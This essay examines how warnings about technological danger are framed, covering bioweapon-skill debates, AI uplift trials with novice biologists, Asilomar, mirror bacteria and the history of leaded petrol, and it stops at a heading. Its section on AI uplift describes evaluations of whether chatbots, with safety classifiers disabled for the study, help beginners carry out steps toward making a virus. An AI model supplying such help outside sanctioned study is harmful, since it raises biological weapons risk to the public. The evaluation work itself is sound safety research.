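Vogel's main examples are two laboratory achievements that caused alarm. In 2002, a team led by Eckard Wimmer made a synthetic poliovirus, and in 2003 another team made a synthetic virus in two weeks. Someone using the biotech revolution frame would see a dangerous ability becoming quicker and easier within a year. According to a 2021 reader's summary of "Framing Biosecurity", Vogel looked at the work behind the announcements and found that the scientists had relied on standard laboratory methods and years of effort rather than new technology. Wimmer's team struggled with one of the basic steps, and the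 two-week result came after seven years of experiments, with many failed attempts.

This corrects the impression that anyone could have done the same, but seven years is how long experts took to do it for the first time. The next group would start with their published results and might need much less time, depending on how much of their skill the first group was able to write down.

The history of weapons programmes suggests that they often could not write down enough for others to repeat their work. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence specialist at George Mason University, describes how the Soviet Union moved production of an anthrax weapon from the Russian institute that had designed it to a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The staff there received samples and extensive instructions but could not make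 the weapon until some of its designers came to work alongside them. Even then, they needed three more years to adapt the process to the new site. The whole effort took five years, although the state programme had strong incentives to succeed.

In *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?*, Vogel (2013) also applies her argument to intelligence failures, including the case of Iraq's alleged mobile laboratories. In February 2003, the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the United Nations Security Council that Iraq had mobile biological weapons factories. The claim depended heavily on an Iraqi defector known as Curveball, who later admitted that he had made it up. Investigators found no such factories after the invasion. For Vogel, the case is one of several in which social and political factors and analysts' untested assumptions distorted American assessments. It shows the effect of a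 frame less clearly than the poliovirus case does, because an invented eyewitness account can fool people whatever they believe about biology. But a frame centred on equipment may have made the story more plausible, if it led analysts to focus on whether such a vehicle could exist rather than whether a team could run a weapons programme inside one.

Vogel suggests that agencies prefer the biotech revolution frame because terrorists are hard to find and learn about, so analysts concentrate on technologies, which they can study. The nuclear planners had similarly concentrated on blast, which they knew how to calculate. The planners overlooked a large effect, whereas the intelligence analysts, if Vogel is right, treated a technical possibility as something a terrorist group could readily do.

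### Testing the biosocial frame with AI

Chatbots pose a problem for Vogel's argument because they are more than a written source. A novice can describe what went wrong, upload a photograph and ask what to do next, which is a little like having an experienced colleague. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Help of this quality should let beginners do much more in a laboratory if knowledge was the main barrier, but it should make less difference if the main barrier was hands-on skill.

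*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public experiment on this question. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. Everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants worked alone, with no instruction beyond safety and AI training, on five tasks that together represent the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

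The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Very few did, and the AI group did no better.

| Completed all three core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

This fits Vogel's view better than the biotech revolution frame. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment. Over the weeks, people who had the chatbots came to find them less helpful, while people without them grew more convinced that the chatbots would have been useful.

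But with only nine successes among 153 people, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The result is statistically compatible with AI reducing the chance of success by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues calculate that even if AI had doubled the odds of finishing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it.

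The partial results were more favourable to AI. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and on 21 of those steps, more people in the AI group succeeded. From the pooled data, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Because they chose this analysis after the trial and the range includes no benefit, the estimate supports running a larger experiment but doesn't prove a modest effect.

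Beginners can learn some tacit skills in eight weeks, which counts against the idea that a lack of hands-on skill is what stops them. The researchers had expected cell culture, which means keeping living cells healthy and uncontaminated, to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. Yet 55 per cent of the internet-only group and 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, with the AI group doing so about six days sooner.

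The trial also left out much of what Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley consider difficult. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and materials, and nobody had to combine the tasks into one continuous project. Because participants worked alone, the results cannot show how much a team's shared experience matters, or whether AI could replace it. An organisation would face all of these problems before it had a virus, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley stresses that turning a biological agent into a weapon takes much more work.

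### Why the result may not hold for later models

The participants used models from the summer of 2025, and some of their failures came from bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a reanalysis by RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, of one task in which people had to use a computer to choose components and a method before doing any laboratory work. The original study counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right components. Only 12 of them finished the task, which made it look as if most had failed for lack of manual skill.

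Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks and found that many of these people had requested both right and wrong components and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 of the 56 began their last attempt with a plan that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, a rate of 41 per cent, which is about twice the rate for all 56. Some of the failures that looked like poor laboratory technique were therefore mistakes made while planning at a computer. The 41 per cent may be too high for beginners in general, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. Still, the researchers found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that had misled people, and that they handle poorly worded questions better.

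AI already seems to help novices a great deal with work done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that beginners with AI outperformed those with only the internet, and even outperformed experts. This is also a warning about relying on one kind of test, because someone who looked only at computer tasks would expect AI to transform what novices can do, while someone who looked only at the main laboratory result would expect it to change nothing.

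Researchers disagree about how reassuring the need for practical skill is. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that people use the term "tacit knowledge" for skills that differ widely in difficulty. Beginners can learn basic manual techniques in days or weeks, while diagnosing an unfamiliar failure may take years of experience. In their view, the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills, so inexperience is a poor defence. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warn that relying on tacit knowledge in safety assessments may create a false sense of security. On this view, Vogel's frame could hide a danger, as the blast frame did, if an organisation kept assuming that beginners lack the necessary skill and stopped checking.

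Ben Ouagrham-Gormley responds to this kind of argument by saying that a beginner cannot tell good AI advice from bad, and that even perfect instructions do not give anyone the skill to carry them out. Better models weaken the first point, because a user with fewer errors to catch needs less judgement, but they do not remove the second. The cell culture result suggests that how much AI advice helps a beginner differs from task to task, which is hard to see in either frame.

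A similar laboratory trial with newer models would help settle the matter, but so far developers have tended to run cheaper studies. In one, described in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection had novices plan a hypothetical project on paper with either its Beam model or a rival, Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model gave them material help. But the sample was small and included a significant outlier, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory, so the study is weak evidence that the models are harmless. Reflection reports that it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

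Automation may change which skills matter before those trials are finished. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, discusses AutoDNA, a Shanghai laboratory where AI agents turn plain-language requests into molecular biology experiments and run the equipment. People built the laboratory, prepared and restocked its supplies and dealt with some breakdowns, and the demonstrations involved no living cells. The researchers did not show that a novice could use it for dangerous work. But the person who types the request no longer has to be the one with the practical skill, so an assessment that tests only that person could miss much of what the laboratory can do.

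## What is left out when specialists write the warning themselves?

Sometimes the people who issue a warning are the people whose work it would restrict. This happened in the early 1970s, when molecular biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different species. They noticed the danger first and understood the techniques best, but they also had the most to lose if anyone stopped the research.

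### From a phone call to federal rules

In June 1971, Robert Pollack, a young researcher at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, phoned the Stanford biologist Paul Berg about an experiment. Berg planned to put genes from SV40, a virus that causes tumours in animals, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Pollack feared that the altered bacteria might give people cancer. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study written to see what the episode could teach people working on AI risk, reports that Berg was annoyed at first. But he consulted colleagues and put the experiment on hold.

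Within two years, such experiments had become much easier. At a conference in June 1973, Herbert Boyer described a simple way to join DNA from any two organisms. The audience was excited but worried, and voted to write to the US National Academy of Sciences, which set up a committee under Berg. In July 1974 the committee published a letter asking scientists to postpone two kinds of experiment. One was putting genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance into plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own. The other involved DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours. The committee kept the list short, partly so that colleagues would accept it. Grace found that researchers everywhere observed the pause, although many disagreed with it and nobody could enforce it.

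In February 1975, about 140 researchers met at the Asilomar conference centre on the Californian coast to decide whether to end the pause. Lawyers, journalists and company scientists also attended. The researchers agreed to resume work under rules that matched the estimated risk of each experiment to one of four levels of containment, which the blog post *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (Making Science Public, 2026) lists as minimal, low, moderate and high. The lowest level required little more than a lab coat and good habits, while the highest required airlocks and treated exhaust air. The scientists also called for "biological containment", the use of weakened strains of *E. coli* that should die outside the laboratory. They judged a few experiments too dangerous to do at all.

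The scientists had still not agreed by the last night, when Roger Dworkin, a law professor, told them what they might be liable for if their work hurt someone. His talk frightened many of them, and they produced recommendations the next day. The organisers had hoped to avoid a vote, but participants insisted on one and overwhelmingly approved the statement. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, voted against it, although he had signed the 1974 letter.

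In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, turned the recommendations into guidelines that its grant-holders had to follow. Companies followed them voluntarily. Researchers then made huge numbers of recombinant organisms without serious harm, and the NIH relaxed the rules in stages. By 1995, Berg and his fellow organiser Maxine Singer wrote that most of these experiments were unregulated and that good high schools taught some of them.

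### How the danger became a matter of laboratory safety

The Asilomar organisers defined the problem as an organism that might escape and make people ill, and the remedy as containment. Biologists could work on that problem with what they already knew. Other people's worries about genetic engineering fit this definition less well.

David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the meeting by ruling out discussion of weapons and of the genetic modification of human beings. He thought questions about modifying people were full of values and politics and would confuse the technical discussion. He had worried about military uses of biology for years, but Berg later explained that participants felt they had no control over germ warfare and preferred to deal with the immediate issue. One working group wrote a warning about weapons anyway and recommended a treaty to ban them.

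Participants at Asilomar set aside some issues that turned out to matter a great deal. *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Cobb, 2025) reports that the Soviet Union had recently started a secret biological weapons programme, and that members of its friendly delegation at the meeting were involved. Participants also didn't debate commercial control, although several large companies had sent researchers. A few weeks before the meeting, Berg had been horrified to discover that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, were secretly seeking a patent on a key technique. Cobb thinks that if this had come out in time, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way of getting rich.

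The narrow agenda also helped to keep the government out. According to *Asilomar déjà vu?* (Stevens and Newman, 2025), Baltimore told an MIT audience in 1974 that the coming meeting was a way of "avoiding governmental responses", which he expected to be too restrictive. Stevens and Newman have long criticized the biotechnology industry, but Grace also found that both attendees and critics often named this motive.

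### The case against the narrow question

Charles Weiner, a historian of science, complained that the Asilomar meeting had focused "on the means, not the ends". Biologists discussed how to handle a modified organism safely, but not what anyone should modify or why. Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a history of the controversy, added that the biologists mostly assessed the hazards of experiments they wanted to do themselves. Susan Wright, another historian, criticised Asilomar as an insular form of government in which scientists assumed they could keep politics out of their subject and regulate themselves.

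In a passage from *Science* (2025) that the Center for Genetics and Society published, Benjamin Hurlbut, a scholar of science and democracy, argues that the real legacy of the Asilomar conference is the habit of scientific self-regulation rather than any specific rule. He thinks this habit may win public acquiescence for a while but has ended up producing distrust. *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025), from the Ford School of Public Policy, summarises an editorial in which Shobita Parthasarathy suggests that the conference may have made it harder for scientists to consider the concerns of the wider public around the world.

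Some evidence suggests that the specialists were poorly placed to judge even the narrow question. Few were experts in epidemiology or public health. Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that scientists tended to think their own experiments were safe while doubting other people's. Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away his concerns if his own work had been at stake.

People outside the field could still raise wider questions after Asilomar, so the claim that the conference determined what later debate could cover goes too far. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own ban on recombinant DNA research and then set up a review board made up mostly of non-scientists. Scientists and ethicists have since held large international summits on altering human embryos, which most countries prohibit. But outsiders had to raise their questions in other forums, and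 scientists still wrote the first draft of the rules for laboratory research by default.

Some omissions also mattered more than others. A debate about germ warfare at Asilomar would hardly have exposed a secret state programme, let alone stopped it. The patent is a stronger example for the critics, because participants could have discussed who should own the technique and profit from it, and at least one organiser knew that this was already an open question.

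### What the scientists gained by keeping it narrow

Baltimore and Berg both say the conference succeeded because they restricted it to scientific questions. Scientists later tried a similar process for stem-cell research, and according to Grace it failed because the main disagreements were ethical. If the four-day conference had also had to settle the ethics of human modification, it might well have ended without any rules, and the pause would have continued or collapsed.

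A narrow promise was also easier to enforce. Making Science Public points out that the scientists at Asilomar committed themselves to a definite course of action, so the NIH could make it an official requirement. Because the guidelines dealt with measurable hazards, officials could relax them as evidence came in. If the rules had rested on objections to altering life, it would have been harder to say what evidence would justify relaxing them.

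The Asilomar rules were useful whether or not recombinant DNA was dangerous, because they forced many newcomers to learn how to handle microbes. The field had grown so fast that these researchers had never learned, and their methods shocked experienced colleagues. Once research resumed, it also led to engineered microbes that now make insulin and many other drugs.

Boyer called the 1975 meeting a nightmare, and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the new technique with him, said colleagues had been afraid to voice contrary opinions. In Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, Luis Campos, a historian at Rice University, says some remember the meeting as responsible self-government, others as a needless disruption of science, and others as an elitist exercise that shut people out.

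### Did the pause go too far?

Whether the pause was an over-reaction depends partly on how unfamiliar the danger was in 1974. Grace judges it novel in some respects. The organisms would be new, and biologists could now combine genes from species that were not thought to exchange them in nature, so the harmlessness of most natural microbes was weak evidence that the new ones would be safe. But people had seen species do serious damage on new continents, and microbiologists knew that laboratory mutants were usually weak. People would respond to a new disease much as they would to an old one, with gloves, quarantine and hospital care, although laboratories in 1975 did not handle even natural pathogens well.

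The risk was also poorly understood. Scientists had no clear set of past cases to learn from, so they reasoned in quite different ways. Bernard Davis argued from natural selection that a bacterium burdened with foreign genes would lose out to its wild relatives. Allan Campbell, a Stanford biologist, worried about spreading genes that let microbes take nitrogen from the air. He thought this was extremely unlikely to disturb the chemistry of whole ecosystems, but that if it did, the result could be far worse than a few thousand extra cancer deaths. Watson heckled that nobody could measure the risks. He took this as a reason to carry on, though it could equally have been a reason to wait.

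The feared accidents did not happen, and Grace reports wide agreement that the research turned out to be fairly safe. Biologists later discovered that microbes take up foreign DNA all the time, which helps explain why. The averted-harm problem is less serious here than it might seem, because researchers carried on for decades after the NIH loosened its rules, and someone would probably have noticed by now if ordinary recombinant bacteria could easily cause epidemics. The record provides much less evidence about the experiments that scientists judged too dangerous, since few people have done them.

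The alarm was false for most ordinary experiments. That does not make the pause a mistake, because its supporters could think disaster unlikely and still have good reason to wait. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the delay of about seven months led to 1,000 deaths by holding back later medicines, and that an epidemic would have killed a million people. The pause would then have been worth it if it lowered the chance of an epidemic by more than 0.1 percentage points.

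It would help to know what probabilities scientists privately assigned in 1974, and what they could have learned from the infectious-disease specialists they mostly did not consult. Because everyone paused, there are no laboratories that kept working to compare with those that stopped. Grace found that scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have known better. She tentatively sides with the majority at the time, who thought the concern worth acting on. That seems right for the pause, which was short and covered few experiments. It is harder to say whether the later guidelines were too strict.

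It is also unclear whether the precautions would have worked against a real threat. The weakened *E. coli* proved hardier than its designers believed. Grace imagines an organism that escapes about once a month and better procedures that halve the rate. If the organism caused stomach aches, those procedures would prevent half of them, but if a single escape could destroy civilisation, they would delay the catastrophe by about a month.

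### Asilomar again, with everyone invited

In February 2025, Campos and the synthetic biologist Drew Endy brought about 300 people to Asilomar for a meeting called "The Spirit of Asilomar". The participants included social scientists, artists, activists and members of Indigenous groups, and a fifth were younger researchers. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist, told Michigan Public (2025) part of the reason for including a wider range of people than in 1975. So few people did this work then that they could more or less control it themselves, he said, but the tools are now cheap and widespread. He no longer thinks researchers alone should decide.

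The meeting took up much of what its predecessor had left out. Participants debated biological weapons, the ownership and fair distribution of biotechnology, and who should decide which organisms are made. They also spent hours discussing how to measure the environmental risks of releasing modified organisms. Someone asked whether the US Environmental Protection Agency already had a framework for this and was told that it did not.

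The meeting produced 27 "entreaties" rather than a single set of rules, and each needed the support of only a tenth of the participants. Cobb, who took part, thinks this suited a meeting meant to begin discussions rather than finish them. Making Science Public criticizes the format because people who sign an entreaty ask others to act and promise nothing themselves, which leaves regulators with no commitment to turn into policy. Widening the question had exposed more of the disagreements but made it harder to settle.

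Even this meeting neglected two subjects. Stevens and Newman had complained beforehand that human genetic engineering was missing from the agenda again, and Cobb confirms that nobody debated it. Participants also said little about gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a pathogen new abilities, for example to study how it might become more dangerous. The organisers had explicitly proposed that subject, so a narrow agenda cannot explain why it got so little attention. Cobb suggests that participants were mainly interested in commercial technology, and gain-of-function work has no commercial use.

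### Mirror bacteria

Two months before the anniversary, specialists had issued another warning about their own field. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed nucleotides. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would use the opposite forms throughout.

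*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*, argued that nobody should create mirror life. Its 38 authors included immunologists, ecologists and plant scientists as well as synthetic biologists, so they covered more of the relevant expertise than the scientists at Asilomar had. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* names two of them, Kate Adamala and Michael Kay, as biochemists who had once hoped to help create mirror life. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the US National Science Foundation awarded nearly $4 million for work towards mirror cells as recently as 2019.

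Adamala and colleagues put lethal infection first among the possible harms. Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, and in experiments mirror proteins do not reliably trigger antibodies. Ordinary bacteria often enter the body through small breaks in the skin or gut, and immune defences normally clear them, but mirror bacteria might keep growing. Outdoors, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many predators might be unable to digest them. The researchers could not rule out a mirror bacterium that spread through many ecosystems and killed a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

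The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria wanted much stricter limits than containment. They rejected weakened strains like those Asilomar had relied on, because accidents happen, bacteria evolve, and someone else could remove the safeguards. Their argument thus included deliberate misuse, which Baltimore had ruled out of discussion in 1975. They asked governments not to permit research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and funders to say that they would not pay for it. They also wanted to prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, and suggested monitoring purchases of some mirror components.

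They recommended no new limits on making individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as long-lasting drugs, or on most research into synthetic cells. Their proposal would therefore leave most of the specialists' current work unrestricted. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the co-authors do not believe anyone is still trying to make mirror bacteria. A critic in Weiner's tradition might find this convenient for the specialists. But the distinction also has a biological basis, because mirror bacteria could reproduce, unlike mirror proteins.

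### Doubts about the mirror warning

The main scientific objection concerns uncertainty. The technical report published with the warning is about 300 pages long, and Asimov Press notes that the words "may" and "possible" appear in it hundreds of times. According to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, British scientific advisers have pointed out that reversed molecules might help a bacterium evade immunity but also hinder some of the ways it infects cells. The scientists who wrote the warning reply that it might not need those methods. The case for concern made in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, is that a mirror bacterium would only have to grow to do harm.

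Nobody can settle this directly without building the organism. With recombinant DNA, scientists could start cautiously and relax the rules as harmless results accumulated. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* rejects that approach for mirror life, because containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeded. Researchers can still study how single mirror molecules interact with the immune system, as Adamala and colleagues suggest. A strong immune response to them would be a reason to worry less.

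Stevens and Newman questioned the priorities rather than the biology. They reported that some critics wondered why mirror life, which nobody can yet make, was treated as so urgent while gain-of-function research on existing pathogens received little serious attention. The complaint rests partly on the claim that better laboratory oversight could have prevented the COVID pandemic, whose origin is disputed. Even so, the comparison shows a real advantage of the mirror-life warning. Most biologists lose nothing by agreeing to it, while restricting gain-of-function work would stop experiments already under way.

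The authors have also played a large part in the discussion that followed. One of them, James Smith, directs the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which asked the National Academies to hold the workshop recorded in *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). The workshop covered benefits as well as risks, so the request doesn't show that the fund controlled the conclusions. But a sceptic could reasonably ask for a review that the authors neither requested nor organised.

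### Where mirror life stands in 2026

Officials have taken up the central request quickly. In March 2026, the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, according to BBC Science Focus. In July, the United States Government (2026) published a policy to stop what it considers the riskiest biological research. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson welcomes a footnote that adds creating mirror organisms to the "dangerous gain-of-function" work that federal agencies may no longer fund. The policy should take effect in mid-November, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026).

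So American officials placed mirror life in a category they had designed for altered pathogens. This let them cut off federal funding quickly, but it tied a fairly uncontroversial ban to a very controversial one. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*, describes complaints that the vague wording could discourage useful research on infectious disease. It also notes that some scientists consider a ban on mirror-life research premature, and that no government had yet passed a law against such research. The American rule covers federal funding, so controlling privately funded work may require new legislation.

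International agreement is further off. Specialists met in Singapore on 28 September to discuss mirror life. RAND advises the United States to begin by working with China, since a ban in one country would not stop a laboratory in another. The July policy also prohibits federal funding for researchers in China, which removes one way of working together.

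## Why was leaded petrol sold for decades after the warnings, when CFCs were restricted within years?

Officials can act quickly on a warning and then reverse their decision. In late 1924, New York City, Philadelphia and many other American cities and states banned leaded petrol after several workers who made the additive began hallucinating and died. It went back on sale in 1926, and Americans burned it for about 60 more years. CFCs stayed in use for less time after the first clear warning about them, in 1974. American agencies banned them from most spray cans within four years, and in 1987 governments agreed on a treaty to cut production.

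The two products had a lot in common. Thomas Midgley of General Motors developed both, and the chemical company DuPont made both. Both did their damage slowly and harmed people who had never bought them.

### Deaths at the refinery

In early car engines, fuel often ignited at the wrong moment and made the engine "knock". This limited how tightly engineers could compress the fuel and air, and so how much power they could get. In 1921 Midgley's team found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped the knock. General Motors and its partners later set up the Ethyl Corporation to sell it.

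Rosner and Markowitz, in *A 'Gift of God'?*, use officials' letters to show that the first warnings about leaded petrol came before it went on sale. In October 1922 a chemist, William Mansfield Clark, told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably linger at street level on busy roads. A senior official there wanted experiments, but the director who would have run them objected that they might take a year and suggested relying on the industry for data. When the Surgeon General asked DuPont's chairman about the danger, Midgley replied that "no actual experimental data has been taken", but he still expected the average street to be almost free of lead.

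General Motors then paid the US Bureau of Mines to study the exhaust. In 1924 the Ethyl Corporation obtained the right to approve the results before publication. The bureau's staff avoided the word "lead" even in letters to each other because, one superintendent explained, it was "apt to prejudice somewhat against its use". The petrol was sold as "ethyl", so drivers had no reason to connect it with the lead that had crippled painters and potters.

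Between 26 and 30 October 1924, five of the 49 men at Standard Oil's tetraethyl lead plant in New Jersey died, and 35 others fell seriously ill. Kovarik's *The Ethyl conflict & the media* puts total deaths among refinery workers at 17 or more. Newspapers wrote about "looney gas". The day after the fifth death at Standard Oil, the Bureau of Mines published a report that found no danger to the public. Experts at Harvard called it inadequate, and critics objected that the researchers had used too few animals for too short a time.

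The deaths made people afraid of concentrated lead, which drove men mad within days. A company could promise to prevent that with masks, rubber gloves and better discipline. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, was worried about slower poisoning. According to *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, he predicted in a speech in April 1925 that it would develop "so insidiously" that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed. In a letter about a report that called the fuel harmless, Henderson (1925) noted that the report itself admitted garage workers would face a lead hazard comparable to that of painters.

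### One day in Washington

The Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, called a conference for 20 May 1925, and the makers suspended sales beforehand. In his opening remarks, printed in the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925), he said that no federal law allowed his service to control the shipment of tetraethyl lead between states, even if it proved harmful. He could investigate and inform the public, but only states and cities could restrict sales. He added that the assurances he had received made him confident that nobody would need to use such powers.

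Henderson asked for a federal law. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the country's leading authority on lead poisoning, said that a factory could control its own conditions, "but how can you control the whole country?" Haven Emerson, a professor of public health at Columbia, objected to measuring the danger by deaths, since lead could disable people without killing them.

The industry defended leaded petrol by appealing to progress. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died in experiments. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official, argued that 27 months of public use should have been long enough to reveal any poisonings. *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* reports that he was also a paid consultant to the Ethyl Corporation. A week earlier, he had written privately that he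 agreed with a colleague who wanted to keep lead away from the public, but that he feared human progress could not continue under such restrictions.

Participants had expected several days of discussion, including some on alternatives to lead, but they went home after less than seven hours, having asked Cumming to appoint a committee of seven experts. The committee studied 252 people over about seven months, among them garage attendants, drivers and factory workers. In January 1926 it reported "no good grounds" for banning leaded petrol, provided proper regulations controlled its distribution and use. The members also warned that wider use might create conditions they had not seen, and that even slight storage of lead in the body might eventually cause chronic disease. They urged the government to keep investigating.

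The Public Health Service took the advice of Robert Kehoe, a physician who worked for the industry, and left further studies to the companies at their own expense. The Ethyl Corporation voluntarily adopted the committee's safety measures for workers, and sales of leaded petrol resumed. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop calling the fuel dangerous.

### Kehoe's model

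General Motors had hired Kehoe in 1924 to investigate the illnesses at its plants. He became medical director of the Ethyl Corporation and head of a laboratory in Cincinnati that the industry built. The industry also paid his salary, except for one dollar a year from the university. For about four decades he was the leading American authority on lead, and his three-part model of how it did harm prevailed in the profession.

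First, Kehoe held that lead in the body was natural. He had compared men who handled tetraethyl lead with other men in the same plant, and found lead in both groups. Critics at the 1925 conference pointed out that everyone in the building might have breathed the fumes. Kehoe eventually accepted this and looked for a better comparison in a farming village outside Mexico City. The villagers' food, utensils and excreta contained lead too, so he concluded that people had always absorbed it. He also fed lead to volunteers and found that most came to excrete as much each day as they took in.

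This balance between intake and excretion did not by itself show that the amount of lead in the body was safe. In a simple model, if someone takes in an amount *I* of lead each day and excretes a fraction *k* of the lead in their body, the amount in their body will level off at *I*/*k*. If they take in twice as much, intake and excretion will balance again, but with twice as much lead in the body.

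Second, Kehoe held that lead did harm only above a threshold. He told a Senate hearing in 1966 that doctors had not found poisoning in young children with less than roughly 80 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. He put the safe level in air at about 100 micrograms per cubic metre. Thresholds like these were an advance for factories, where managers could measure the air and move sick workers to other jobs. But Kehoe defined poisoning by symptoms that a doctor could recognise, so milder effects did not count.

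The third part was a rule about what evidence would justify ending sales. Kehoe promised the 1925 conference that the companies would stop selling leaded petrol at once if anyone showed an "actual hazard". Until then, he said, nobody should give up such a valuable product on the basis of opinion. In *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, Nriagu (1998) argues that because the industry controlled most of the research, it could always find some uncertainty and was never likely to have to keep the promise.

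Together, these ideas led people to treat the exposure of a whole population as a problem of workplace hygiene. The 1926 committee gave detailed advice on protecting workers but recommended only further study for the public. Police officers on traffic duty had no manager to test the air they breathed, and Kehoe would not have recognised symptoms of lead exposure in a small child. Anyone looking for harm in factories would find it, then see it decline as conditions improved.

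### Who has to prove what

The framing of a warning can also assign the burden of proof, which determines what happens before anyone knows whether a remedy is needed. At the conference, M. DeM. Touart, a New York hospital director, proposed the opposite of Kehoe's rule. He said that because leaded petrol was under suspicion, companies should withhold it until someone had conclusively shown that it was not poisonous.

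The committee studied a few hundred adults over seven months, and its findings could not establish whether leaded petrol was safe for the public. Sales resumed under Kehoe's rule, which allowed them unless the fuel was shown to be dangerous. The same report would have kept the fuel off the market under Touart's rule, which required proof of safety first.

Touart's rule has a serious weakness, which Cole, a defender of leaded petrol, described in 1975. Nobody can be absolutely certain that a substance is harmless, so a society that demanded such proof could hardly use anything new. But there are many possible standards between conclusive proof of harm and conclusive proof of safety. David Edsall, the dean of Harvard Medical School, had told the conference that only careful and prolonged study could justify calling the fuel safe. Companies could have met that standard by funding independent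 studies of drivers, traffic police and children before selling the fuel nationwide.

Officials can also shift the burden of proof by choosing what to ask experts. In the 1980s the British government in effect asked a Medical Research Council panel whether the evidence proved that lead was obviously harming British children. The panel reported in 1988 that nobody could conclude that urban lead levels at the time were "definitely harmful". If the government had asked for the lowest exposure at which researchers could detect an effect, the panel would have given a more alarming answer based on much the same studies.

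### Typical is not natural

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, became interested in environmental lead when it kept contaminating the rock samples he was using to work out the age of the Earth. He developed extremely clean methods to exclude it, which also let him measure how much lead the environment contained before people had added more. He and his colleagues later studied Greenland ice, ancient mummies and tuna from the deep Pacific.

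In a paper of September 1965, Patterson attacked the first part of Kehoe's model. Kehoe had treated the amount of lead commonly found in people as normal, and therefore natural and harmless. Patterson wanted to call that amount "typical" and reserve "natural" for the amount present before human pollution. He estimated that Americans typically carried about 100 times the natural amount. He put the natural level in air at 0.0005 micrograms per cubic metre. City air contained more than 1 microgram, more than 2,000 times as much.

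This explains why Kehoe's comparisons had shown so little. The Mexican villagers he studied had also been exposed to lead. Similarly, a researcher who compared people smoking 20 cigarettes a day with people smoking 18 would find little difference in their health, and might wrongly conclude that tobacco was harmless.

Kehoe reviewed the paper for the journal. He thought it naive but recommended publication so that other scientists could demolish it in public. At the Senate hearing in 1966, Patterson attacked the threshold as well. He told Senator Edmund Muskie that the body responds to lead along a continuum, with classical poisoning at only one extreme. He also accused health agencies of failing in their duty by working with the industry to decide whether its product was dangerous.

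Patterson had shown that the fact that a level of lead was common was no evidence that it was safe. This removed the main reason for assuming that nobody needed to look for subtler harm. He had not shown that typical levels made anyone ill, since people can live safely with far more of some substances than their ancestors did.

### What children's teeth showed

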